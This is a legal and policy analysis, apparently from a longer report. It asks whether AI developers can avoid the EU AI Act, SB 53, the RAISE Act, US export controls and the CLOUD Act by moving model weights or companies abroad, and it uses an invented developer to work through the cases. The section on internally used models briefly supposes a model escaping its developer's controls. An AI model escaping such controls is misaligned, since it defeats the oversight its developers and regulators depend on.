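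## Whom do AI safety laws bind?

A developer cannot escape the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act just by giving a subsidiary legal title to its model weights. The EU law applies to the company that puts a model on the European market under its own name, and the two state laws apply mainly to the company that trained the model. Tamarisk, the invented AI developer, would have much the same duties whether its Irish subsidiary or its Californian parent owned the weights. Changing which company in the group sells the model would matter more.

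### The provider under the AI Act

The AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, on the "provider". A provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark (current text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that gives its model away can also be a provider.

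Ownership is not part of this definition. If Tamarisk Inc. trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Germany, Tamarisk Inc. is the provider, even though it needs a licence from its own subsidiary to do so.

The words "has one developed" allow a different arrangement. Tamarisk Ireland could pay the Californian engineers to develop the model, much as Apple's Irish companies paid for research in California, and then sell it to Europeans under its own name. The Irish company would then probably be the provider. It would have to document the training and test the model for dangerous abilities, but its two employees could do neither without the parent's help. The duties would also fall on a company inside the EU, where the European Commission can enforce them more easily.

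### Placing a model on the European market

The Act covers providers who place models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. This is a market-access rule, so Tamarisk's incorporation in Delaware and its cluster in Texas make no difference.

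The EU AI Act can apply to a model even if customers never receive its weights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers counts API and cloud access, as well as downloads, as ways of providing a model. According to Freshfields, the guidelines also count a chatbot on a website. Whether remote use transfers a model is unsettled in US export law, but it hardly matters under the AI Act. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

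A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a model there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission why. Tamarisk Ireland could do this job for its parent without owning anything. A provider of an open-source model needs a representative only if the model presents systemic risk.

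### Models with systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are mainly those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Wang and colleagues argue that regulators like such measures because they are easy to define, but that the measures are often poor proxies for harm. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

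The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will do so. Under the guidelines (copy published by PPC Land, 2025), providers should estimate the amount of computing before the main training run begins. Tamarisk might therefore have to notify the Commission about a model it has planned but not yet trained. It could argue that the model will not present systemic risk, but it could not rely on its safeguards to show this, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

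Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" against attack. The Act does not limit this last duty to infrastructure in Europe. To sell its model in Germany, Tamarisk may have to secure its servers in Texas and Singapore, where the EU has no territorial authority.

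### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

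An Irish subsidiary might lower the maximum fine. If the Tamarisk group has a turnover of €7.3 billion, 3% of that is €219 million. If Tamarisk Ireland were the provider and its turnover consisted of €1 billion in licence fees, 3% would be only €30 million. The Commission could reply that EU competition law treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single undertaking, and that the AI Act should be applied the same way. No court has yet decided this question.

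The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but Cooley notes that the duties for general-purpose models and the August 2026 enforcement date stayed in place. The main change for a group like Tamarisk concerns AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose developer belongs to the same undertaking as the model's developer. Before the amendment, the same provider had to have developed both the model and the system. Tamarisk therefore can't move its chatbot to a national regulator by having one company provide the model and another the chatbot. This look-through rule decides only who supervises the chatbot.

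For these systems, the AI Office can inspect a company's business premises in the EU, so inspectors could enter a Tamarisk office in Dublin but not the company's headquarters in San Francisco. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. With a turnover of €20 million a day, Tamarisk could owe €1 million a day.

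### California's frontier developer

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates "frontier developers". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes these as developers that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

Transferring the finished weights to Tamarisk Ireland does not change the fact that Tamarisk Inc. trained the model. For the next training run, Tamarisk Inc. could try having Tamarisk Ireland rent the cluster and hire the Californian engineers as contractors. But those engineers would still design and start the run, so it would be hard to argue that Tamarisk Inc., their employer, had not trained the model.

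The law adds duties for "large" frontier developers. According to the National Law Review, these are developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. If Tamarisk Inc. earned $200 million and the Irish company earned $1 billion, Tamarisk Inc. would count as large. Apple's method of recording foreign sales in Ireland would therefore not bring a developer below the threshold.

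A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Steptoe suggests that its affiliates could include major investors. But the statute defines an affiliate by control, so a minority investor without control would not count. A start-up with no sales could raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model without counting as a large developer. It would have to report serious incidents but would not have to publish a framework.

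Another gap concerns buyers. If Tamarisk sold its model outright to an unrelated company that only ran it, the buyer would not be a frontier developer under the wording of the definition, because it would not have trained anything. This would be true even if the buyer had the only copy.

SB 53 does not expressly limit the definition to companies in California. This makes no difference to Tamarisk Inc., which has its headquarters there, but California would need some connection with a developer in London or Hangzhou to enforce the law against it. Selling to Californians might be enough. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states. But that law only set conditions for sales in California, whereas SB 53 regulates how a developer runs its business.

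The state's Attorney General enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million (BillTrack50). For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2%. The EU could fine the same company at least €15 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The amendments replaced this spending threshold with tests close to California's: training a model with more than 10^26 operations and, for the main duties, revenue above $500 million.

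New York will be stricter in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

The June 2025 bill applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Tamarisk has no staff or servers there, but its New York customers would probably be enough to bring it under the bill. A developer with no other link to the state could avoid the bill's requirements by refusing those customers.

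Under the same bill, if a developer transferred all of the intellectual property rights in a model and kept none, the recipient took over the developer's duties. A clause like this fills the gap that California's law leaves for buyers. It would not have helped Tamarisk Inc., which could have passed on its duties only by giving up its licence to the model, and with it the business of selling access.

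### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 allows for federal standards to replace some of its requirements. The federal government has been more interested in stopping state laws than in adding federal standards. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override one and a court could strike one down, but neither had done so to SB 53 or the RAISE Act by the autumn of 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Later proposals have been narrower, and some would replace the state rules with federal ones. A developer that plans around a state law therefore has to allow for the possibility that it will be overridden or struck down.

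The table shows how the three laws apply to Tamarisk as it is now organised.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main connecting factor | Offering the model in the EU | Training the model | Training the model, with a link to New York |
| Company with the duties | Tamarisk Inc. | Tamarisk Inc. | Tamarisk Inc. |
| Effect of Irish title | None | None | None while the parent keeps a licence |
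| Start date | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### Models used only inside the company

Tamarisk might keep its most capable model for its own engineers, who could use it to write code and design the next model. Someone could still steal the weights, and the model could damage the company's systems or escape its controls.

California's law covers this case because its duties begin with training, not with a sale. According to MultiState (2025), a developer must report a critical safety incident even if it happens inside the company. A large developer's framework must also cover the risks of internal use, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. The revenue test is again the weak point, because a laboratory that sells nothing may have a powerful internal model and no revenue. The duties about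 internal use would then not apply unless the laboratory had an affiliate with enough revenue.

The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act excludes models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that also writes code for Tamarisk's products would not meet that condition. But the Act separately excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and this exclusion has no "sole purpose" test.

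The Commission's guidelines reduce the gap by treating some internal use as placing a model on the market. Internal use counts if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. If Tamarisk used an unreleased model to screen every request from its European customers, the model would probably be covered.

A model that only helps to design its successor is a harder case. The Commission could argue that the finished product depends on the model. Tamarisk could answer that designing a product is development, which the Act excludes. Tamarisk's argument seems stronger, because the exclusion is in the Act itself and the guidelines cannot override it. The gap is therefore widest for models that do AI research, which may be among a company's most capable.

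The outcome is different if Tamarisk later releases the model, because the guidelines treat everything from the start of the main training run as part of one model's lifecycle and expect the provider to assess systemic risks throughout. Tamarisk would then have a reason to keep records of how it tested and used the model internally. The Commission may not learn that the model exists if Tamarisk never releases it.

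### Leaving a market

A developer can avoid the AI Act by not offering its model in the EU, but customers who build products on the model may bring it there. If Tamarisk supplies its model to a Brazilian software company, and that company builds it into a product sold in Portugal, the model has reached the EU market. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, Tamarisk is still the provider unless it has explicitly excluded use in the EU. If it has, the Brazilian company becomes the provider.

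A contract term can therefore move the duties to another company, which a transfer of title to a subsidiary does not do. The Brazilian company would then have to document how Tamarisk trained the model, which it may be unable to find out. If it can't comply, it should keep the product out of Europe, so the clause would actually withdraw the model from that market. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images similarly withheld rights from individuals and companies based in the EU.

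Europeans can still be harmed by a model used from abroad after its developer leaves the EU market. If a criminal in another country used Tamarisk's model to attack a Portuguese hospital, the harm in Portugal would not by itself make the AI Act's duties for model providers apply.

Tamarisk could not leave California in the same way. Even if it blocked every Californian customer, it would still be the company that trained the model, and its headquarters and engineers would still be in San Francisco.

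### Geographic gaps in the AI Act

A company might also try to keep its AI outside the EU while still earning money from Europeans. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe several ways to do this in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, a study of "avoision", or conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Their examples are mostly hypotheses supported by analogies from other fields, since they found little evidence of companies avoiding the AI Act in practice.

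Suppose an employer in Berlin sends job applications to a contractor in Texas. An AI system scores them, a recruiter in Texas reads the scores, and the employer receives only the recruiter's shortlist. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". The contractor could argue that the employer used the recruiter's decision, not the system's output.

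This argument depends on what the recruiter does. If she only forwards the ten highest-scoring applications, the employer is in effect using the system's output. If she reads every application and often disagrees with the system, the contractor has a better case. Recital 22 supports a broad reading, because it gives preventing circumvention as a reason for covering foreign companies and mentions European firms that contract work out to companies abroad.

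Yew and colleagues acknowledge the recital but think the human decision could still leave room for doubt. That is fair, because recitals are not binding. The Act also has no general ban on circumvention in its articles, unlike the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms.

The provision about output applies only to AI systems, so it does not cover the provider of a model as such. The Commission's guidelines partly make up for this. If the contractor in Texas had developed its own general-purpose model and could not provide the recruitment service without it, the guidelines might treat the model as placed on the EU market. Yew and colleagues do not consider the guidelines, because they presented their paper a month before the Commission published them.

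A second example puts ordinary software between the AI and the customer. Several AI models label the speech, images and sound in a video, and a simple program combines the labels into one tag for a European search engine. Yew and colleagues suggest that the tag may not count as an AI system's output. This seems weaker than the recruiter example, because the Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include both the models and the program that combines their labels, and the tag is the output of that whole system.

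The suggestion about moving servers is the weakest. The Act applies to companies using AI systems if those companies are established in the EU, wherever their computers are. Yew and colleagues note this provision but infer from it that companies may choose to run their computations elsewhere. A bank in Frankfurt that moved its AI system to a server in Texas would still be established in the EU, so the Act would still apply to it.

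The American precedent that Yew and colleagues cite supports the same conclusion. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to its analysis of photographs because the work took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. Yew and colleagues also suggest training abroad to avoid EU copyright law, but recital 106 of the EU AI Act is meant to prevent this.

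One estimate puts the cost of compliance at up to €400,000 for an AI system or model. That might persuade a small company to restructure, but it is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A large developer is more likely to worry about delaying a release or giving the Commission confidential information.

### Fining a company with no local assets

The AI Act can apply to a company that the Commission has little power to punish. If Tamarisk had no subsidiary, servers or bank accounts in the EU, the Commission could still fine it, but American courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines. An authorised representative gives the Commission someone to contact but no assets to seize, and a provider that ignores the Act might not appoint one.

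European data protection authorities have already faced this problem. France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied with its order. When the Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

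A company that wants European customers is easier for regulators to reach, because it usually depends on other businesses to serve them. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. The Commission could put similar pressure on a model provider through app stores, cloud companies and business customers.

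This works much better for a hosted service than for published weights. Removing DeepSeek's app did not affect copies of its models that people had already downloaded.

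## Could a US developer move itself or its weights abroad?

Manus moved its headquarters and core staff out of China before the government intervened. A leading US developer would probably not get that far. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that the president could stop such a company from leaving, and probably would. Redwood is considering a company that wants to escape the US government's leverage completely, perhaps because of new regulations or political pressure, and would therefore have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property.

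A developer could also take the much smaller step of keeping its weights on a foreign server. This is easy, but American courts can still reach the weights if someone in the United States can retrieve them.

### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Taiwanese outlet SUN Media (2026) reports from the same research that the US share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share of chips by number is higher, at about 18%, but many of those chips are less powerful.

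The largest sites follow the same pattern. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts three in China among the roughly 60 largest running or under construction. According to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*, 15 of the 20 leading markets for the big cloud companies' data centres are in the United States and only one, Dublin, is in Europe.

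Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most frontier developers rent their chips, so they could move their offices without moving any hardware. One reader, objecting in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, suggested that a company could move to Europe and keep using American data centres.

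A US developer could move itself or its weights abroad, but it would not escape US control. The US government could order the cloud provider to cut the company off, and renting servers in Sweden would make little difference if the provider were Amazon. These figures don't show how much computing each developer uses in each country, and Redwood found no good estimates of that.

### Chips, money, files and people

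Shipping chips from Texas to the company's own building in Dublin is an export, even though nobody sells anything. That shipment would not normally need a licence today, because BIS, the export-control agency, aims its chip restrictions mainly at China and other countries of concern. Redwood argues that the executive branch could add a licence requirement without asking Congress.

Redwood also doubts that a company could smuggle its chips out, since smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time and a frontier company would need millions. Small shipments can add up, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) into China by the end of 2025. But a famous company emptying its data centres would be much easier to notice than many small shipments.

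Funding is another obstacle. One reader cited Crunchbase figures showing $340 billion of venture investment in the United States in 2025 and $58 billion in Europe. A developer that moved abroad could still raise money from American investors, who often invest in foreign companies. The loss of funding would be severe only if the US government imposed sanctions, because even foreign banks would then avoid the company to protect their own American business.

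Redwood's least convincing claim is that moving the weights would be illegal. A reader replied that AI weights are not currently under export restrictions, which is right for most destinations. BIS would have to act before a move to one of those destinations became illegal, as it did with its letter to Anthropic in June 2026. A developer that uploaded its weights to Dublin before announcing its departure might break no rule. BIS could still restrict what happened to the copy next, because it would remain a US-origin item, but it could not undo the upload.

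The government has the least power over people, because employees can resign and emigrate. Redwood accepts this but argues that what they remember would not be enough to compete with the companies they had left. Mistral, a French developer founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, is some evidence for each side, since it built a serious business but not a leading model. Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, did build one, but they used American chips and largely American money, which fits Redwood's view that a team needs more than its own knowledge.

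### The emergency powers law

Export rules control the movement of items, so to freeze bank accounts or block contracts, the president would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law behind most US economic sanctions. Under the statute, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and must make a new declaration for each new threat.

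That condition is an awkward fit for a departing American company, because the company makes its decision to leave in the United States. Redwood expects the government to describe the threat as powerful AI falling outside US control. A president could also point to foreign governments that want the technology. Courts rarely second-guess such declarations, so the condition might not be much of a barrier in practice.

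The president can block dealings in property under US jurisdiction only if the law's other requirement is also met, which is that a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest" in the property. Redwood argues that a company could hardly relocate without creating such an interest. It would need contracts with a foreign landlord, electricity supplier and bank, and the president could prohibit each one.

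If Tamarisk, the invented developer, assigned its Irish subsidiary, Tamarisk Ireland, title to the weights, the assignment would not be an export. But it would give a foreign company an interest in them, so the president could block the assignment or later dealings under IEEPA. Keeping legal title in California and giving the subsidiary only the economic benefit, as Apple did, would not avoid this. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a case about an Illinois charity that had legal title to its own frozen assets, a federal appeals court held that beneficial interests count under IEEPA.

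### The exception for information

IEEPA does not let the president directly or indirectly regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials". Lawyers call this exception the Berman Amendment. The examples in the statute include publications, films, photographs and news wire feeds.

TikTok relied on it in 2020, when the Commerce Department tried to stop American companies from distributing and hosting the app. The government said it was restricting only transactions between businesses, not what users could post. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the bans probably exceeded the government's authority under IEEPA, because their purpose and effect were to stop Americans from exchanging videos and other material. It blocked the first ban nine days after TikTok sued. According to the American Society of International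 Law (ASIL, 2021), a second federal judge also granted an injunction and stressed the word "indirectly".

A developer could use these rulings most easily to defend its models' answers. If the president used IEEPA to stop Tamarisk from sending legal summaries to Canada, the case would closely resemble TikTok's. Weights would be harder to defend. They are information in the everyday sense, and the exception applies regardless of format, but nobody reads them and they work more like software. The Treasury's Iran sanctions rules already exclude exports of software subject to the export regulations from the exception, and the government would presumably treat weights the same way.

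The exception would help least with servers, payments and staff. The TikTok court distinguished *Walsh v. Brady*, in which an importer of Cuban posters challenged restrictions on travel to Cuba and lost because travel was too remote from importing the posters. A ban on moving Tamarisk's servers to Sweden looks more like *Walsh*, because customers could still receive answers from Texas.

Courts have not decided how the exception applies to AI models. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, although the Commerce Department had relied on a different statute. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

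Litigation is therefore a stronger objection to Redwood's argument about money than to its argument about chips. The Supreme Court also limited IEEPA in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), ruling that it does not authorise tariffs. Redwood replies that a tariff is a tax, whereas blocking a transaction is an outright restriction of the kind the law describes. That seems right. A president who wanted to avoid the dispute could also use export controls, which have no similar exception for information and are harder to challenge in court.

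### Leaving slowly, with permission

A company might not need to move its existing chips. It could leave them in Texas and put all its new ones in another country. Global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If that continued and a developer grew at the same rate, the chips it has now would make up about 30% of its capacity in a year and 9% in two years.

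This is a better plan than shipping millions of chips, but it requires a steady supply of new ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, and BIS can restrict chips made abroad with American equipment, as it did against the Chinese company Huawei. Redwood also expects officials to notice a gradual move. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have required some American cloud companies to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States.

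A friendly host government could make the move more attractive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find in *The Compute Coalition* that how quickly a country can supply power matters more to the return on a data centre than energy costs or tax incentives. In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured group of countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Month in International Trade* (2026). But BIS is a US agency and could reverse that decision. A host that depends on the United States for chips and defence can more easily offer a developer electricity and land than independence from the United States.

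The weakest part of Redwood's argument is its prediction that the government would intervene. Its evidence includes the White House's description of AI dominance as a "national security imperative" and support in both parties for restricting chip sales. Most of this evidence concerns keeping AI from China, so it is a weaker guide to what would happen under a president who likes the company's founders or has just been promised that half the new jobs will be in Ohio.

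One reader asked how the prediction fits with the administration's willingness to let Nvidia sell chips to China. Redwood's author accepted this as weak evidence against the prediction, but pointed out that chip sales bring profits to American companies and that the government can stop them later, while a company that has left is much harder to bring back.

When US companies used inversions to reincorporate abroad, Congress changed how it taxed them but did not forbid the move. Washington might similarly not try very hard to stop Tamarisk if it acquired an Irish parent and changed nothing else, but Tamarisk's engineers and servers would still be under American authority. A president is most likely to block the moves that would give a developer real independence.

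### The e-mails in Dublin

Storing only the weights abroad avoids most of these obstacles, but it is unclear whether this puts the weights out of reach of US law. American courts have considered a similar question about e-mail.

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's e-mails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but withheld the e-mails, which were on a server in Dublin. Its staff could retrieve them without leaving the United States. The government argued that this access was enough, because the warrant was addressed to Microsoft and Microsoft would disclose the e-mails in the United States. Microsoft replied that the search would take place in Ireland.

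A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in July 2016, because Congress had not indicated that warrants under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 applied abroad. For about 20 months, the location of the server determined whether such a warrant could reach the data in that court's territory.

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires communications and cloud providers to disclose covered data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant, and in April the Supreme Court ended the case without deciding who had been right about the old law.

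### Does the CLOUD Act cover weights?

The act does not mention AI or model weights. It covers the contents of communications and information about customers when a communications or cloud provider holds them. How it applies to Tamarisk depends on whose server the weights are on.

If Tamarisk stores the weights in Sweden on servers rented from Amazon, a warrant could probably require Amazon to hand over a copy, since the law covers data that customers upload for storage or processing. Investigators would first have to persuade a judge that the file was likely to contain evidence of a crime. Amazon might also have only an encrypted copy, and the CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt data.

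If Tamarisk keeps the weights on its own Swedish server, it is not holding them for a customer, and the act probably does not apply. But under ordinary American rules on evidence, a court can still order a company to produce material in its possession, custody or control, including material abroad. A parent company usually controls what its wholly owned subsidiary holds, so giving the weights to Tamarisk Ireland would not normally prevent such an order.

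"Control" in these rules is therefore broader than custody (actually having a copy). Courts differ on whether it requires a legal right to obtain the material or only the practical ability. Tamarisk Inc. would have both as long as its engineers could log in to the Swedish server.

The US government has reasoned in much the same way about other countries. In 2020 the Commerce Department considered TikTok's American user data especially vulnerable because Alibaba held a backup of it. Although the backup was in Singapore, Alibaba was a Chinese company and had to obey Chinese law.

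The CLOUD Act only covers disclosure. Investigators can use it to get a copy of the weights, but it doesn't let officials make Tamarisk delete the original, stop running the model or test it for dangerous abilities. For that, the government would need another law, such as the export regulations or California's SB 53. The act also doesn't make foreign storage lawful if sending the file abroad required a licence.

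To put the weights beyond American reach, Tamarisk would have to give them to a foreign custodian with no significant American business and ensure that nobody in the United States had the right or ability to recall them. The Californian engineers who built the model would then lose access to it too.

### When two governments claim the same file

Storing weights abroad usually adds a second government's authority without removing the first.

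The CLOUD Act deals with part of this problem. A provider can ask an American court to cancel or change a demand if the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and if complying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a suitable agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The provider could not do this if the cloud customer were Tamarisk Inc., because it is an American company. Tamarisk Ireland might qualify, but only for data in a country with an agreement.

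In other cases, American courts weigh the two countries' interests, and the foreign law does not automatically take priority. The Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a French law against disclosing evidence did not take away an American court's power to demand it. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. If a developer kept a copy of its weights in Shanghai, an American court could order it to produce the copy while China ordered it not to.

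The conflict could be sharper if the dispute were about whether to keep the model running. Suppose the Commerce Department ordered Tamarisk to shut down its Swedish copy, but Sweden ordered the company to keep it running because Swedish hospitals depended on it. Swedish police could take control of the data centre, and American prosecutors could charge the executives in San Francisco. Sweden might be unable to open the model file if the decryption key were in California. If the Swedish staff had the key, the executives might be unable to carry out the American order.

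## Would Apple's structure work for model weights, and what rules would stop it?

An AI developer could copy Apple's contracts, but it would gain little. US export rules and the main AI safety laws would still apply after it transferred legal title to the weights to an Irish subsidiary, and most of Apple's tax saving is no longer available. Training the next model abroad or relocating the whole company would change more, but both are slow and hard to hide. The structure works best against laws with narrow definitions, and legislatures can rewrite those definitions.

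### What developers disclose

The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 is for a Delaware company, but a company's place of incorporation doesn't show which part of the group owns its models. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic also tells investors that its models may come under US export rules and admits that its compliance measures have not always worked. Both statements would be equally true if an Irish subsidiary owned the weights.

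Anthropic has a growing office in Dublin and plans to add 200 jobs in sales, engineering and finance by 2027, according to IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026). Engineers in Dublin could one day help an Irish company pass a substance test. But Anthropic would need many of these people to serve European customers even if its California company kept all rights to the weights.

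OpenAI's Irish company offers better evidence. It became the direct provider of OpenAI's services to EU users on 15 February 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland*. Its role looks like that of Apple Sales International, which sold iPhones to Europeans from Cork, but it earns its money differently. According to OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024, its parent pays it enough to cover its costs plus a margin. The Irish company acts as an agent in contracts with customers, so it does not count their full payments as its own revenue.

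Under such an arrangement, profit is based on costs rather than sales, as it was under the formula Ireland once applied to Apple's Irish branch. But OpenAI Ireland is presumably an agent for one of its American parents rather than for a stateless head office. By the end of 2024, 21 months after its incorporation, OpenAI Ireland had accumulated only about €442,000 in profit.

OpenAI Ireland also had no entry for intangible assets on its balance sheet, and its long-term assets totalled less than €600,000. A subsidiary that had bought the European rights to ChatGPT would normally record what it paid, even though accounting rules often keep technology a company developed itself off the balance sheet. OpenAI had therefore probably not sold those rights to its Irish company by the end of 2024. It could have granted a licence without an upfront price, or made a different arrangement since.

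### Four ways to move a model

Suppose Tamarisk Inc., the invented Californian developer, still owned its weights. It could assign title to them to Tamarisk Ireland, send a copy abroad, have the Irish company train the next model, or relocate everything. The table shows which rules would still apply. The China column assumes the developer starts in Hangzhou instead of San Francisco.

| Move | Tax | US export rules | Chinese export rules | Safety laws |
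| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title only | Apply: the transfer needs a fair price, and most of the profit still belongs where the engineers work | Still cover every copy, but the assignment is not an export | Apply: the assignment is an export | Apply as before |
| A copy of the weights | Apply much as before | Apply: the upload is an export, though most destinations need no licence | Apply under the draft, more lightly if the developer keeps custody | Apply as before |
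| Future training | Apply: profit moves only if the people directing the work move | Apply to code and know-how sent abroad, but perhaps not to the new weights | Apply to methods sent abroad | EU law applies if the model is sold there; California's hold weakens |
| The whole company | Apply: the United States may tax the new parent as American | Apply to whatever leaves, and the government can add licence requirements | Apply, and Beijing may cancel a later sale | EU law applies if the model is sold there; state laws are harder to enforce |

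Moving title to the weights, or a copy of them, abroad would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because the government's aim, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), was to prevent foreign nationals from using the models. Moving staff to Dublin beforehand could have made things worse, because more of Anthropic's own employees would have been foreign nationals.

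Training the next model abroad has the best chance of changing which rules apply. If Tamarisk Ireland hired its own research leaders, wrote its own code and rented a cluster in Norway, then under California's SB 53 it would be the company that trained the model. California would then have to rely on the Irish company's sales to Californians to apply the law. The new weights would probably also be outside US export rules, unless they contained enough controlled American technology or a special rule for foreign-made products applied.

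Tamarisk would lose that advantage for any copy it put on a server in Texas, since US export rules cover everything in the country. To keep the advantage, it would have to serve its American customers from abroad. It would also need researchers in Dublin who could run the project, which its two record-keepers could not. With those researchers, Ireland would have a real AI developer, and it would be hard to call the arrangement a way of avoiding regulation.

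Moving the whole company to Ireland could remove a safeguard that depends on its incorporation in Delaware. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter, the responsible development of advanced AI. An Irish parent would have no such duty under Delaware law. Anthropic could write a similar purpose into the Irish company's constitution, but Irish courts would decide what it meant and who could enforce it.

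### Where the comparison with tax fails

Safety duties can't be divided the way income can. Contracts can assign income, and tax authorities can divide it, as they could divide Tamarisk Ireland's licence fees among California, Sweden and Ireland. But either somebody has tested whether the model can help with biological weapons or nobody has, and the result doesn't depend on which company owns the file.

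Most export rules apply to an act, such as sending a copy abroad, or to a person who receives the technology. An agreement between Tamarisk Inc. and Tamarisk Ireland changes neither. The main exception is Chinese law, which treats the agreement itself as an export.

Countries also sign treaties and give companies credit for foreign tax to avoid taxing the same income twice, so Apple needed only one favourable place for its profit. Safety laws have no general equivalent. The EU and California can both demand a risk assessment of the same model, and satisfying California's demand does not exempt Tamarisk from the EU's. Tamarisk would have to avoid each law separately.

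A government can also collect unpaid tax years later, with interest. Ireland recovered more than €14 billion from Apple for a period that had ended a decade earlier. A regulator that discovers in 2036 that Tamarisk sent its weights to an insecure server in 2026 can fine the company but can't retrieve stolen copies. So a rule about weights, unlike a tax rule, usually needs to apply before the transfer.

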